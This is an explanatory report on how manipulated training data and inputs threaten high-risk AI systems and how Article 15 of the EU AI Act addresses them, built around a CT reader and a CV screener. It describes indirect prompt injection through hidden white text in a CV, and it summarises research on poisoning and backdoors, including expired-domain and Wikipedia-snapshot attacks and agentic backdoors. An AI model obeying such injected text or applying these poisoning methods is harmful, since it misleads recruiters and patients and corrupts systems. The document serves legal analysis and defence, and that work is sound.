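# Data integrity and input manipulation in high-risk AI systems: security controls and the EU AI Act

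## Why does a security officer treat data entering an AI model as a matter of integrity?

Many AI systems contain a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers gather data, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Once the system is in use, the model computes outputs from new data. Someone who can change the data at either stage can change what the system does without modifying its software. Security staff call this a loss of integrity. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will also oblige the makers of "high-risk" systems to protect them against manipulated data.

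A CT reader is an AI system that examines computed tomography scans, which are X-ray images of the body in slices, and marks possible tumours for a radiologist to check. If someone manipulates the system, it might overlook a tumour. A CV screener uses a language model to read job applications, then scores and ranks the applicants for a recruiter. Manipulation might move an unqualified applicant to the top of the list, or a qualified one so far down that the recruiter misses them.

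### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security classifies harm to information by which of three properties it affects. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary of the international standards on information security, gives the usual definitions, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, repeats them. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Availability means that authorised users can access and use information when they need it. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness". A leaked medical scan is a breach of confidentiality, an archive that is down during the night shift is a loss of availability, and a scan from which someone has erased a shadow on the lung has lost its integrity.

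Under a literal reading of the ISO wording, a clerk's typing error damages integrity as much as an intruder does. Security officers mostly work with a narrower idea, that nobody has changed the data without authority, because they can act against unauthorised change by deciding who has access and looking for traces of tampering. People easily confuse this narrower idea with data quality, authenticity and provenance.

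Data quality is the fitness of data for its purpose. A radiologist at the end of a long shift might label a scan as clean when it shows a tumour, and the label then goes into the training set unchanged. The label is wrong, even though nobody tampered with it and everyone knows where it came from.

Authenticity is the property of really coming from the claimed source. Suppose a scan leaves the hospital's own scanner and someone on the network alters it on the way to the archive. The scan did come from that scanner, so a check that looks only at the sender will pass it, yet the content has changed. (Digital signatures exist partly for this reason, since they test origin and content together.)

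Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. A public collection may contain a genuine, unaltered scan with a correct label but no record of the hospital, the machine or the person who labelled it. Without that record, a developer has no way of knowing that the scan is genuine and the label correct. If the developer later learns of tampering at a particular hospital, they cannot tell whether the scan came from there.

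### Data that works like program code

The security officer's argument starts from the controls that most organisations already place on the code of an important system. Only a few people may change the code, a colleague reviews each change, and a log records it. Organisations do this because the code determines what the system does.

In a system built on a trained model, the code determines less than it used to. Call the training procedure T, the training data D and the resulting parameters θ. Training then amounts to

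θ = T(D),

and in use the model f takes an input x and produces an output

y = f(x, θ),

give or take some randomness that developers build into language models. Programmers write T and f. An attacker who can touch neither still has two ways to reach y. Changing D alters θ and so, potentially, the response to every later input. Changing x alters one response. The definition of training data that CEN-CENELEC take from the AI Act fits this picture: it is data used for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". If the reason for guarding code is that it determines behaviour, the same reason covers D and x, and an unauthorised change to either works like an unauthorised change to the program.

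The likeness is even closer in language models, because they receive both instructions and data as text. A sentence in a CV can act as a command to the model that reads it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Although the applicant was entitled to send the CV, the command can reasonably be called unauthorised, because permission to supply data does not include permission to program the system. An employer who invites people to describe themselves is not authorising them to set their own scores. A control that only checks whether the CV arrived unchanged will miss this attack.

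The comparison with code is also imperfect because manipulation through data is harder to aim, and harder to find and undo. A programmer can usually predict the effect of a changed line of code, whereas one altered scan among a hundred thousand may have no effect, and only experiments can show how many it takes. A reviewer can read a suspicious line of code and delete it, but nobody can simply read through a model's parameters to find the record that caused an unwanted behaviour, and removing that behaviour may require retraining. A model's behaviour also depends on system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model) and other settings, which the draft standard groups under the heading "configuration".

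Security authorities agree with the security officer. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, links data security to the accuracy, integrity and trustworthiness of AI outputs in every phase from development to operation. The guidance is good evidence of professional consensus, but not of how often anyone attacks a model this way.

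### The data scientist's objection

A data scientist may find this concern overblown. Training sets have always contained wrong labels, duplicates and blurred images, and data scientists deal with them by cleaning the data, getting second readings and testing models on data not used in training. Models also tolerate a fair amount of noise, and a wrong label affects training in the same way whether a tired radiologist or an intruder entered it. On this view, bad data is a quality problem, and the people who understand the data should handle it.

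The point about the training procedure is correct, and the ISO definition of integrity supports it, since "accuracy" covers both kinds of error. But unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, an attacker chooses which records to change, and chooses changes that will pass the usual checks. If a test set of 10,000 CT scans contains ten of the kind the attacker is targeting, a model that misreads all ten loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which no one would notice. The attacker may not even need the targeted scans to be this rare, because people who can write to the training data can quite often write to the test data as well, and then the measurement itself is unreliable.

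Manipulation also requires a different response from an honest mistake, which someone can fix by correcting the record. Someone has to find out how the intruder got in and what else they changed, close the route and keep the evidence. Data scientists do not normally have the access logs or the mandate for that work.

Still, the objection is partly right. A security officer cannot tell whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, and access control will not correct the tired radiologist's label. Presumably most wrong labels in most data sets are honest mistakes. EU lawmakers treat errors and attacks as distinct problems and want both dealt with. Recital 37 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists "poor robustness or accuracy" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate risks. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC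 likewise leaves the Act's data governance requirements in place alongside its own security measures. In practice the data scientist will often be the first to notice something odd, and needs to know whom to tell.

### Where data enters, and who can write to it

A data flow is any route by which data reaches a model, in training or in use. Whether a flow is dangerous depends largely on who can write to it, which depends on who runs each part of the system. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The company that sells the CT reader is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. For the CV screener, the provider is a software vendor and the deployer is an employer. A hospital that builds its own CT reader and puts it into service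 under its own name is both provider and deployer.

| Data flow | What it does | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fits the model's parameters | The provider's data team; the hospitals, employers, labelling firms and websites that supply records |
| Validation data | Guides the choice of settings and shows when the model has learned too little or too closely | The provider's data team and, often, the same suppliers |
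| Testing data | Gives an independent check of performance before release | The provider's testers; sometimes an outside laboratory or a partner hospital |
| Fine-tuning data | Adapts an already trained model to a task or a site | The provider; sometimes the deployer, with its own records |
| Pre-trained components | Bring in behaviour that a model learned elsewhere | The outside developer; anyone who can replace the files on the site that hosts them |
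| Live inputs | Lead to each individual output | For the CT reader, radiographers and whoever controls the scanners, archive and network; for the CV screener, any applicant |
| Retrieved documents | Add text or records to the input at the moment of use | The deployer's staff; the author of any outside page that the system can fetch |
| Outputs fed back into training | Turn earlier results into new examples | Staff who accept or correct the results; indirectly, whoever supplied the original input |

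The CT reader and the CV screener are most exposed at different points. The CT reader's live inputs come from machines inside the hospital, so an attacker first needs access there. Its training scans are more exposed, because they may come from dozens of institutions and from public collections, each with staff and suppliers the provider has never met. The CV screener is most exposed through its live input, which is open to anyone by design because the employer cannot close it and still receive applications.

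Feedback deserves more attention than it usually gets because it connects a system's use to its later training. If a CV screener decides which applicants recruiters see, and the employer retrains it on the people the employer hired, an applicant hired after tricking the screener this year becomes an example of a good candidate next year. Something similar happens when radiologists accept the CT reader's marks with a click and the provider collects those marks as labels. The official text of the amended AI Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, singles out cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". That wording appears in Article 4a, a provision about bias, but such loops can carry manipulation just as well.

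The draft standard uses "data poisoning" in two senses. Its scope clause limits the term to manipulation of the training dataset and calls manipulation of pre-trained components "model poisoning". Its formal definition of a data poisoning attack also covers data that a system uses or retrieves while running. A security officer who reads that a product withstands "data poisoning" would do well to ask which sense the vendor means.

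### Why the law counts both examples as high-risk

Under the Act, a system can be classed as "high-risk" by two routes, according to the text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The CT reader takes the product-safety route, which has two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I covers medical devices, and software can be a product in its own right, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The CT reader needs a third-party assessment under the Medical Devices Regulation. Without that requirement, it would not qualify by this route, even if doctors relied on it heavily.

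A manufacturer might instead build the same software into a scanner as a component. The July amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. The term still covers any system whose failure would endanger health, and the European Commission treats false negatives, such as missed tumours, as failures.

The CV screener falls under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a system that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters. The system is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people, so a vendor whose product scores applicants will struggle to use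 the exemption. Even a final version of the guidelines would not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Under the amended Article 113 they begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as the CV screener, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the CT reader. Lawmakers moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted a flexible start tied to the arrival of standards, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates. The standards are still mostly missing. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's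 *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. (A harmonised standard gives those who follow it a presumption that they comply with the law.)

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a CT reader before August 2028 can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Article 111 sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

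## What does Article 15 of the AI Act require against manipulated data?

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to give them an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers, such as the hospital and the employer, have separate duties elsewhere in the Act. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text. Most of the provisions on manipulated data are in paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, while paragraph 4, on robustness, covers errors and faults. The European Parliament and Council did not change the article when they amended the Act in July 2026, so analyses of the original wording still apply. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a useful analysis that compares the legal terms with those used by machine-learning researchers.

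### How much protection is "appropriate"?

The Act does not quantify the level of robustness or cybersecurity it requires. Nolte and colleagues infer the standard from Articles 8 and 9. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. Because Article 9 also makes risk management a continuous process, Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must keep reassessing how much robustness is appropriate. The same presumably applies to cybersecurity. Defences that were adequate when the CT reader went on sale may be inadequate three years later if attackers have learned new techniques.

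Measuring the level is harder than it sounds. Researchers often test a model twice, once on ordinary data and once on data that they have disturbed. If A is the chosen measure of performance, then

loss = A(ordinary data) − A(disturbed data),

and a smaller loss means a more robust model. Everything depends on A, and as Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 3, the choice of A is the provider's. Suppose a CT reader passes all 950 healthy scans in a test set of 1,000 and finds 45 of the 50 tumours. Under attack it still passes every healthy scan but finds only 25 tumours. Its overall accuracy has slipped from 99.5% to 97.5%, which looks tolerable, while the share of tumours it finds has fallen from 90% to 50%. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", by analogy with choosing whichever fairness measure flatters a model. Under paragraph 2 the Commission is to encourage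 benchmarks and measurement methods, which might narrow the choice. That paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, although its reference to other performance metrics may be wide enough to include it.

High-risk systems must also perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle", and another article uses "lifetime", which may or may not mean the same thing. The meaning of "lifecycle" matters for poisoned training data because the manipulation happens before there is a product. Article 2(8) exempts development and testing from the requirements unless the provider tests the system in real-world conditions. But that exemption hardly helps a provider, since a model trained on poisoned data is still poisoned when it goes on sale. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have chosen "lifecycle" so that providers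 would also consider the requirements during design. They propose that "consistently" could mean low variance in measured performance over time, and leave the threshold to future standards.

### Accidents in paragraph 4, attacks in paragraph 5

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to alter the system. Nolte and colleagues use intention to distinguish robustness, which concerns accidents, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks.

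Machine-learning researchers call a model's ability to cope with noise or changed conditions non-adversarial robustness, and its ability to withstand deliberately altered inputs adversarial robustness. Nolte and colleagues propose, as a heuristic, that non-adversarial robustness corresponds to "robustness" in the Act and adversarial robustness to "cybersecurity". Under this mapping, a "robustness report" on adversarial examples is evidence for the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5). The match is inexact because cybersecurity also covers, for instance, the theft of a model's parameters, which has little to do with whether its outputs are stable.

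The legal boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly recent. An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to move it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the Act still follows the older usage. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 complicates the boundary further by including accidental events in its definition of a cyberthreat. Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause some confusion, because a certificate under that law can count towards compliance with Article 15.

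A provider has to satisfy both paragraphs, but the boundary between them matters partly because the duties may differ in strictness. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 as a higher standard than "resilient" in paragraph 5 because, they argue, providers can mostly control accidents but not attacks. This reading is debatable, since a manufacturer can no more control when a detector burns out in a hospital basement than whether someone breaks in. "As possible" could also be a concession to what is feasible.

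The boundary also affects which measures providers must take. Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures", whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Yet many common protections against tampering are organisational, such as having a second person approve changes to training labels. Nolte and colleagues point out that other EU security laws explicitly require both kinds, and they leave open whether Article 15 requires organisational measures anyway.

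Paragraph 4 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence later inputs. A CV screener that updates itself after every hiring decision clearly comes under this rule, but one that the employer retrains once a year might not, because Nolte and colleagues read the rule as covering models that update continuously. They add that feedback in other systems may still matter under paragraph 1 if it makes them less accurate.

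### Who is an attacker, and what is a vulnerability?

The first sentence of paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by "exploiting system vulnerabilities". In law, a third party is usually someone outside a relationship, but the article does not specify whether this means someone outside the provider, the deployer or both.

Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", while Recital 76, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties". These phrases cover different people, since a curious researcher may be unauthorised without being malicious, and a malicious supplier may be authorised. The article prevails because recitals explain a law without creating duties. The difference is easy to miss, and in one passage Nolte and colleagues attribute the recital's wording to paragraph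 5.

Nolte and colleagues borrow their definition of "vulnerability" from CVE, a US catalogue of security flaws. It means a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Paragraph 5 also has extra rules for "AI specific" vulnerabilities. To identify these, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining that rules written by a human expert replace the model. A vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear after that change.

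If an attacker alters a few pixels so that the CT reader overlooks a tumour that a radiologist can still see, the vulnerability is AI-specific, because hand-written rules would probably not fail on the same pixels. If the attacker erases the tumour from the image altogether, the rules and the radiologist would miss it too, and the vulnerability is in the archive or network through which the attacker got in. Comparing the system with hand-written rules works in this example, but it becomes guesswork for the many tasks where nobody knows how to write adequate rules.

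According to Recital 76, attackers may go through the "underlying ICT infrastructure", which includes the archive and the network, and providers should take that infrastructure into account "as appropriate". A vendor that runs the CV screener on its own servers has to secure them. The CT reader's manufacturer has less control because the infrastructure belongs to the hospital. The manufacturer can make the software refuse unencrypted connections and explain in the instructions for use how to protect the archive, but it cannot patch the hospital's servers.

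### Five kinds of measure, five threats

For AI-specific vulnerabilities, the provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, so planning only for prevention is not enough. Article 15 does not define these terms. With poisoned training data, prevention might mean restricting who can edit labels, and detection might mean a second reading of a sample of scans. The provider could respond by halting the training run and warning hospitals, and resolve the problem by retraining on a clean copy. "Control for" probably means limiting the effect of attacks that get through.

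| Threat named in paragraph 5 | Description in the Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate the training data set | Someone relabels tumour scans as healthy |
| Model poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate pre-trained components used in training | A vendor builds its CV screener on a language model that someone has tampered with |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | A slight change to a scan hides a tumour from the CT reader |
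| Confidentiality attacks | None | Someone questions the CV screener until it reveals details of past applicants |
| Model flaws | None | Unclear |

"Model flaws" do not really belong in a list of attacks. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to the term in machine-learning research and propose reading it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. A smaller problem is that they describe "model poisoning" as manipulation of the trained model, while the Act mentions only pre-trained components. If an intruder edits the parameters of a finished CV screener on the vendor's server, the Act's description of model poisoning does not cover the intrusion, although the opening sentence of paragraph 5 surely does. They also regard the list as open-ended, which fits the word "include".

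Nolte and colleagues read "where appropriate" as requiring the provider to assess the training data, the pre-trained components, the inputs and the model individually before deciding what is appropriate for each. A manufacturer that trained its CT reader from scratch can skip measures against poisoned components. One that started from a downloaded model would need a good reason to skip them, and Annex IV obliges it to document any trade-offs it made between the Act's requirements.

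### An applicant hides text in a CV

An applicant could add a line in white text on a white background telling the screener to rank them first. The recruiter would not see the line, but the language model would read it. Paragraph 5 is relevant here because the applicant did this on purpose.

The applicant is a third party. Whether they are "unauthorised" is less obvious, because the employer invited them to send a CV and the adjective describes the person, not the attempt. Read literally, the phrase would exclude anyone with permission to submit a file. But attackers often submit adversarial examples through the same channel as everyone else, so this reading would leave the Act's wording on adversarial examples with little effect. It makes more sense to interpret "unauthorised" by what the employer permitted, and permission to send a CV does not include permission to manipulate the screener.

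The Act does not name indirect prompt injection, but a hidden command fits its description of an input designed to make the model err, if obeying the command counts as a mistake. It should count as one in a system meant to rank people on their qualifications. Nolte and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, and place them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

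The answer depends on what the applicant hides. If the white text only lists skills, it would also work on a conventional keyword filter, so by the replacement test the vulnerability is not AI-specific and only the first sentence of paragraph 5 applies. An applicant who openly invents a degree commits fraud but exploits no vulnerability in the system, since a human reader might also believe the claim. Paragraph 5 probably does not help against such fraud.

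### An employee relabels training data

An employee on the manufacturer's data team who has permission to edit labels could mark tumour scans as healthy. This would be a clear case of data poisoning, but the employee is not a third party and has authorised access to the data. Nolte and colleagues do not discuss insiders.

Whether paragraph 5 covers the employee depends on how its list of attacks relates to its opening sentence. If the list only spells out that sentence, it covers only attacks by unauthorised third parties, which excludes the employee. If the list stands on its own, it includes the employee, because the words on data poisoning are not limited to particular attackers.

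The broader reading seems better. A manufacturer has to find falsified labels before it can know who falsified them, so measures that worked only against outsiders would make little sense. The narrow reading would also treat a contractor at a labelling firm differently from an employee who did the same thing. A court that preferred the narrow reading could still rely on paragraph 1, which requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and does not mention third parties. Paragraph 4 fits the case less well if it covers only accidents, although a false label is an "error" whatever the motive.

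Paragraph 5 does not include organisational measures, and this omission is most problematic for manipulated data. Software can log who changed a label, but someone still has to read the log, and the simplest protection is a rule that nobody changes labels alone. Recital 76 helps somewhat because it refers to "suitable measures, such as security controls" without restricting them to technical ones.

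### A sensor fails by accident

When part of a CT scanner's detector breaks, streaks may appear in the images and the software that reads them may miss a tumour. This is the easiest case. Paragraph 4 applies because the fault lies in the system's operating environment, or inside the system if the manufacturer sells scanner and software together. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Here, the software might recognise that a scan is unreadable and refer it to a radiologist instead of marking it.

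It is uncertain how far "as resilient as possible" goes, for instance whether the manufacturer must test its software with every make of scanner. A hospital may also buy a new scanner whose images look different, and the software may then perform worse even though nothing has failed. Nolte and colleagues treat this kind of shift as a robustness matter, which seems right, although "inconsistencies" is then the only word in paragraph 4 that fits. When staff first notice streaks, they cannot know whether the cause was an accident. If it was sabotage, paragraph 5 applies instead.

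### A deployer feeds in doctored data

The opening sentence of paragraph 5 probably does not apply to an employer that manipulates CVs in the following way. Suppose the employer wants to avoid hiring older people, so its staff edit those applicants' CVs before the AI screener reads them, and it then points to the low scores. The edits are deliberate and change the outputs, but the employer uses the system under its own authority, so it is hardly unauthorised, and it is a third party only from the vendor's point of view. It is also not clear that the edits exploit a vulnerability, because the screener may be scoring the altered CVs correctly.

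If the list of attacks is read on its own, it might still apply where the employer designed the edits to make the model err. Even then, the vendor could do little more than record what the system received, and under the words "where appropriate" it would not have to do more. The employer should bear most of the responsibility for this conduct, under discrimination law and its own duties as deployer.

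A lone recruiter who secretly doctors CVs is a stronger case for applying paragraph 5, because the recruiter is outside the vendor and acts without the employer's authority. By contrast, a hospital that built its own CT reader is both provider and deployer, so if it decides to feed in doctored scans, no third party is involved.

### Open wording and missing guidance

Article 15 leaves much unclear, but there is a decent defence for this. Nobody can foresee every attack, as Nolte and colleagues observe, and complete protection is impossible even against a known attack because attackers adapt. A closed list of threats would have become outdated. Prompt injection, for example, is not on the list in paragraph 5, but the open wording still covers it. The article also has to suit products as different as software that reads CT scans and software that screens CVs. EU product law usually handles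 this by setting general requirements and leaving the detail to technical standards.

Most of the detail about these requirements is not yet available. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that standards, once they exist, may lag behind the technology, and that there is no empirical data yet on how hard providers will find it to comply.

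The Commission could fill part of the gap with guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which Article 96 requires it to write but sets no deadline for. It planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list of the AI Office's projects. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any on Article 15, and the draft it released in May covers only which systems are high-risk. The Commission's web page on Article 15 has a short summary, labelled as not legally binding. The summary mentions measures to "prevent" cyber-attacks but omits the other four kinds of measure and the phrase "unauthorised third parties", so it does not help with the cases of the applicant or the employee.

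Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guide to Article 15. Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance* describes the guide, entitled "System robustness", as identifying cybersecurity as a cornerstone. Treating cybersecurity as part of robustness is closer to how machine-learning researchers use the term than to Article 15 itself, which covers robustness in paragraph 4 and cybersecurity in paragraph 5. The guide does not bind authorities in other countries.

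Article 15 may not apply in full to the CT reader. The July amendment lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws already protect people at least as well, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A manufacturer of medical software may therefore learn its duties under Article 15 only a year before they begin.

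## How can training data or a ready-made model be used to corrupt an AI system?

An attacker can corrupt a model through its training data, or publish an already corrupted model for others to build on.

### How poisoning moves the result of training

Each training example pairs an input x with the answer y that the model should give, for instance a CT scan and the label "tumour". A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is, with zero for a perfect answer. Training on n examples means looking for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

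average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)].

For a language model, x is a stretch of text and y is the text that follows. Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the parameters that minimize the training loss are ones the attacker wants.

A very crude CV screener might give every applicant the same score θ, chosen to minimise the squared error against past ratings. The best θ is then the average of those ratings. If recruiters rated eight past applicants at 6 each, training gives θ = 6. An attacker who adds two records with a rating of 1 lowers θ to 5, because (8 × 6 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 5.

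In a real model the effect of a record is much harder to work out. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the attacker's task as one problem nested inside another. With D for the clean data, P for the poisoned examples and G for the attacker's gain, it is to

choose P so that G(θ*) is as large as possible,

where θ* is the θ with the smallest average loss on D and P together.

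The lower line is ordinary training, which the developer carries out in good faith. Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because each candidate P requires a new training run, and the attacker rarely knows D. Attackers therefore use approximations. They may train a substitute model on similar data or simply attach a fixed pattern to some examples.

### Lower accuracy, chosen cases and backdoors

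The gain G depends on the attacker's aim. In an indiscriminate attack, G is the model's error on all cases, so a poisoned CT reader would miss more tumours in all kinds of scans. Researchers often call this an attack on availability because it makes the system useless, although a security officer would record the tampered data as a loss of integrity. Ordinary accuracy tests have a fair chance of catching this kind of attack.

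In a targeted attack, G is the error on chosen cases, such as one patient's scans or one rival's application. The attacker has to know those cases in advance but does not need to alter them once the system is in use. A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and can later add that trigger to any input. However, this requires access both during training and when the system is in use.

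The crude CV screener shows why a backdoor does not change ordinary results. Suppose its score is a + b × t, where t is 1 if the CV contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. The eight genuine CVs, all rated 6, do not contain the phrase. The attacker adds one CV that does, with a rating of 10. The loss is smallest at a = 6 and b = 4, so ordinary applicants still score 6 and anyone who uses the phrase scores 10. Eight million genuine CVs would give the same result, because CVs without the phrase do not affect b. Real training stops short of the exact minimum and spreads each pattern over many parameters, so one example is rarely enough. But adding clean data may do little to weaken a pattern that the data never contains.

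Rechecking the labels will expose some of these attacks, such as those that relabel tumour scans as healthy, but not "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker alters the image almost invisibly and leaves the correct label in place. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that large neural networks can memorise a few poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on the rest, and that existing evaluation methods often fail to measure such subtle effects.

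### Expired domains and well-timed edits

Poisoned examples can corrupt a model only if they end up in its training set, and much of the early research assumed that they would. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider with little money could get them into ten public image collections and Wikipedia.

Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and decide what future downloaders receive. At 2023 prices, a buyer could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million images, for $60. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each collection, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six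 months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. The attackers in this experiment controlled the images but not the captions.

Attacking Wikipedia requires a different approach because volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, mostly to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it. From 18 months of editing history, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles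 into a snapshot. They made no edits themselves, and they expected blocked accounts and editing limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

The prices and the list of vulnerable collections are now out of date. Six of the image collections have since published hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal a swapped picture. But in 2025, joint guidance from CISA and its partners still advised anyone using web-scale data to treat both attacks as viable threats. The attacks matter to the CT reader's manufacturer if it trains on a public collection of links, and to the CV screener's vendor because its language model has almost certainly learned from web text.

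### Does a larger dataset dilute the poison?

Even 0.01% of a modern training set is a large amount of text. If an attacker always needed to control a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. As is usual, they gave larger models more text, typically about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise write normally.

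Souly and colleagues measured success using perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict, and counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the backdoor switched the output from English to German, and when they fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

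The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of the dataset gives a share that shrinks as the model grows, and a spot check becomes less and less useful. If k of N documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads m documents at random comes across at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ.

The last two columns below apply this formula on the assumption that an average document has 1,000 tokens.

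| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents | Chance that 10,000 random documents include one | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 19% | 144,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 6% | 479,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2% | 1.7 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1% | 3.1 million |

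The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned document, which is easy if it is gibberish and hard if it is a plausible paragraph. An acceptance rule such as "no more than 0.1% suspicious records" would pass all four datasets. Random sampling is more practical for small, curated datasets. If 250 of 100,000 CT scans were poisoned, a random sample of about 1,200 would have the same 95% chance of including a poisoned scan.

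Later work supports the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a simple behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of around 50 poisoned examples for planting a backdoor by fine-tuning, across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters. In one commercial model, though, the backdoor produced only the word "Sure", with no harmful text after it.

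Planting more complicated behaviour takes many more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in an agent, a model that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when it saw a trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, ten times the 250 that worked for gibberish, an agent with four billion parameters issued the command on only 1.4% of the test prompts that contained a rare trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. With about 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%. Both figures come from single training runs. The experiment did not vary the size of the dataset, so it cannot settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this kind of attack. It does suggest that the figure of 250 applies to easy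 backdoors and is a poor general estimate of what an attacker needs.

### False medical statements

Poisoned text can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used to train language models. They replaced some of the text with medical misinformation on selected subjects and kept other medical terms as controls. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks.

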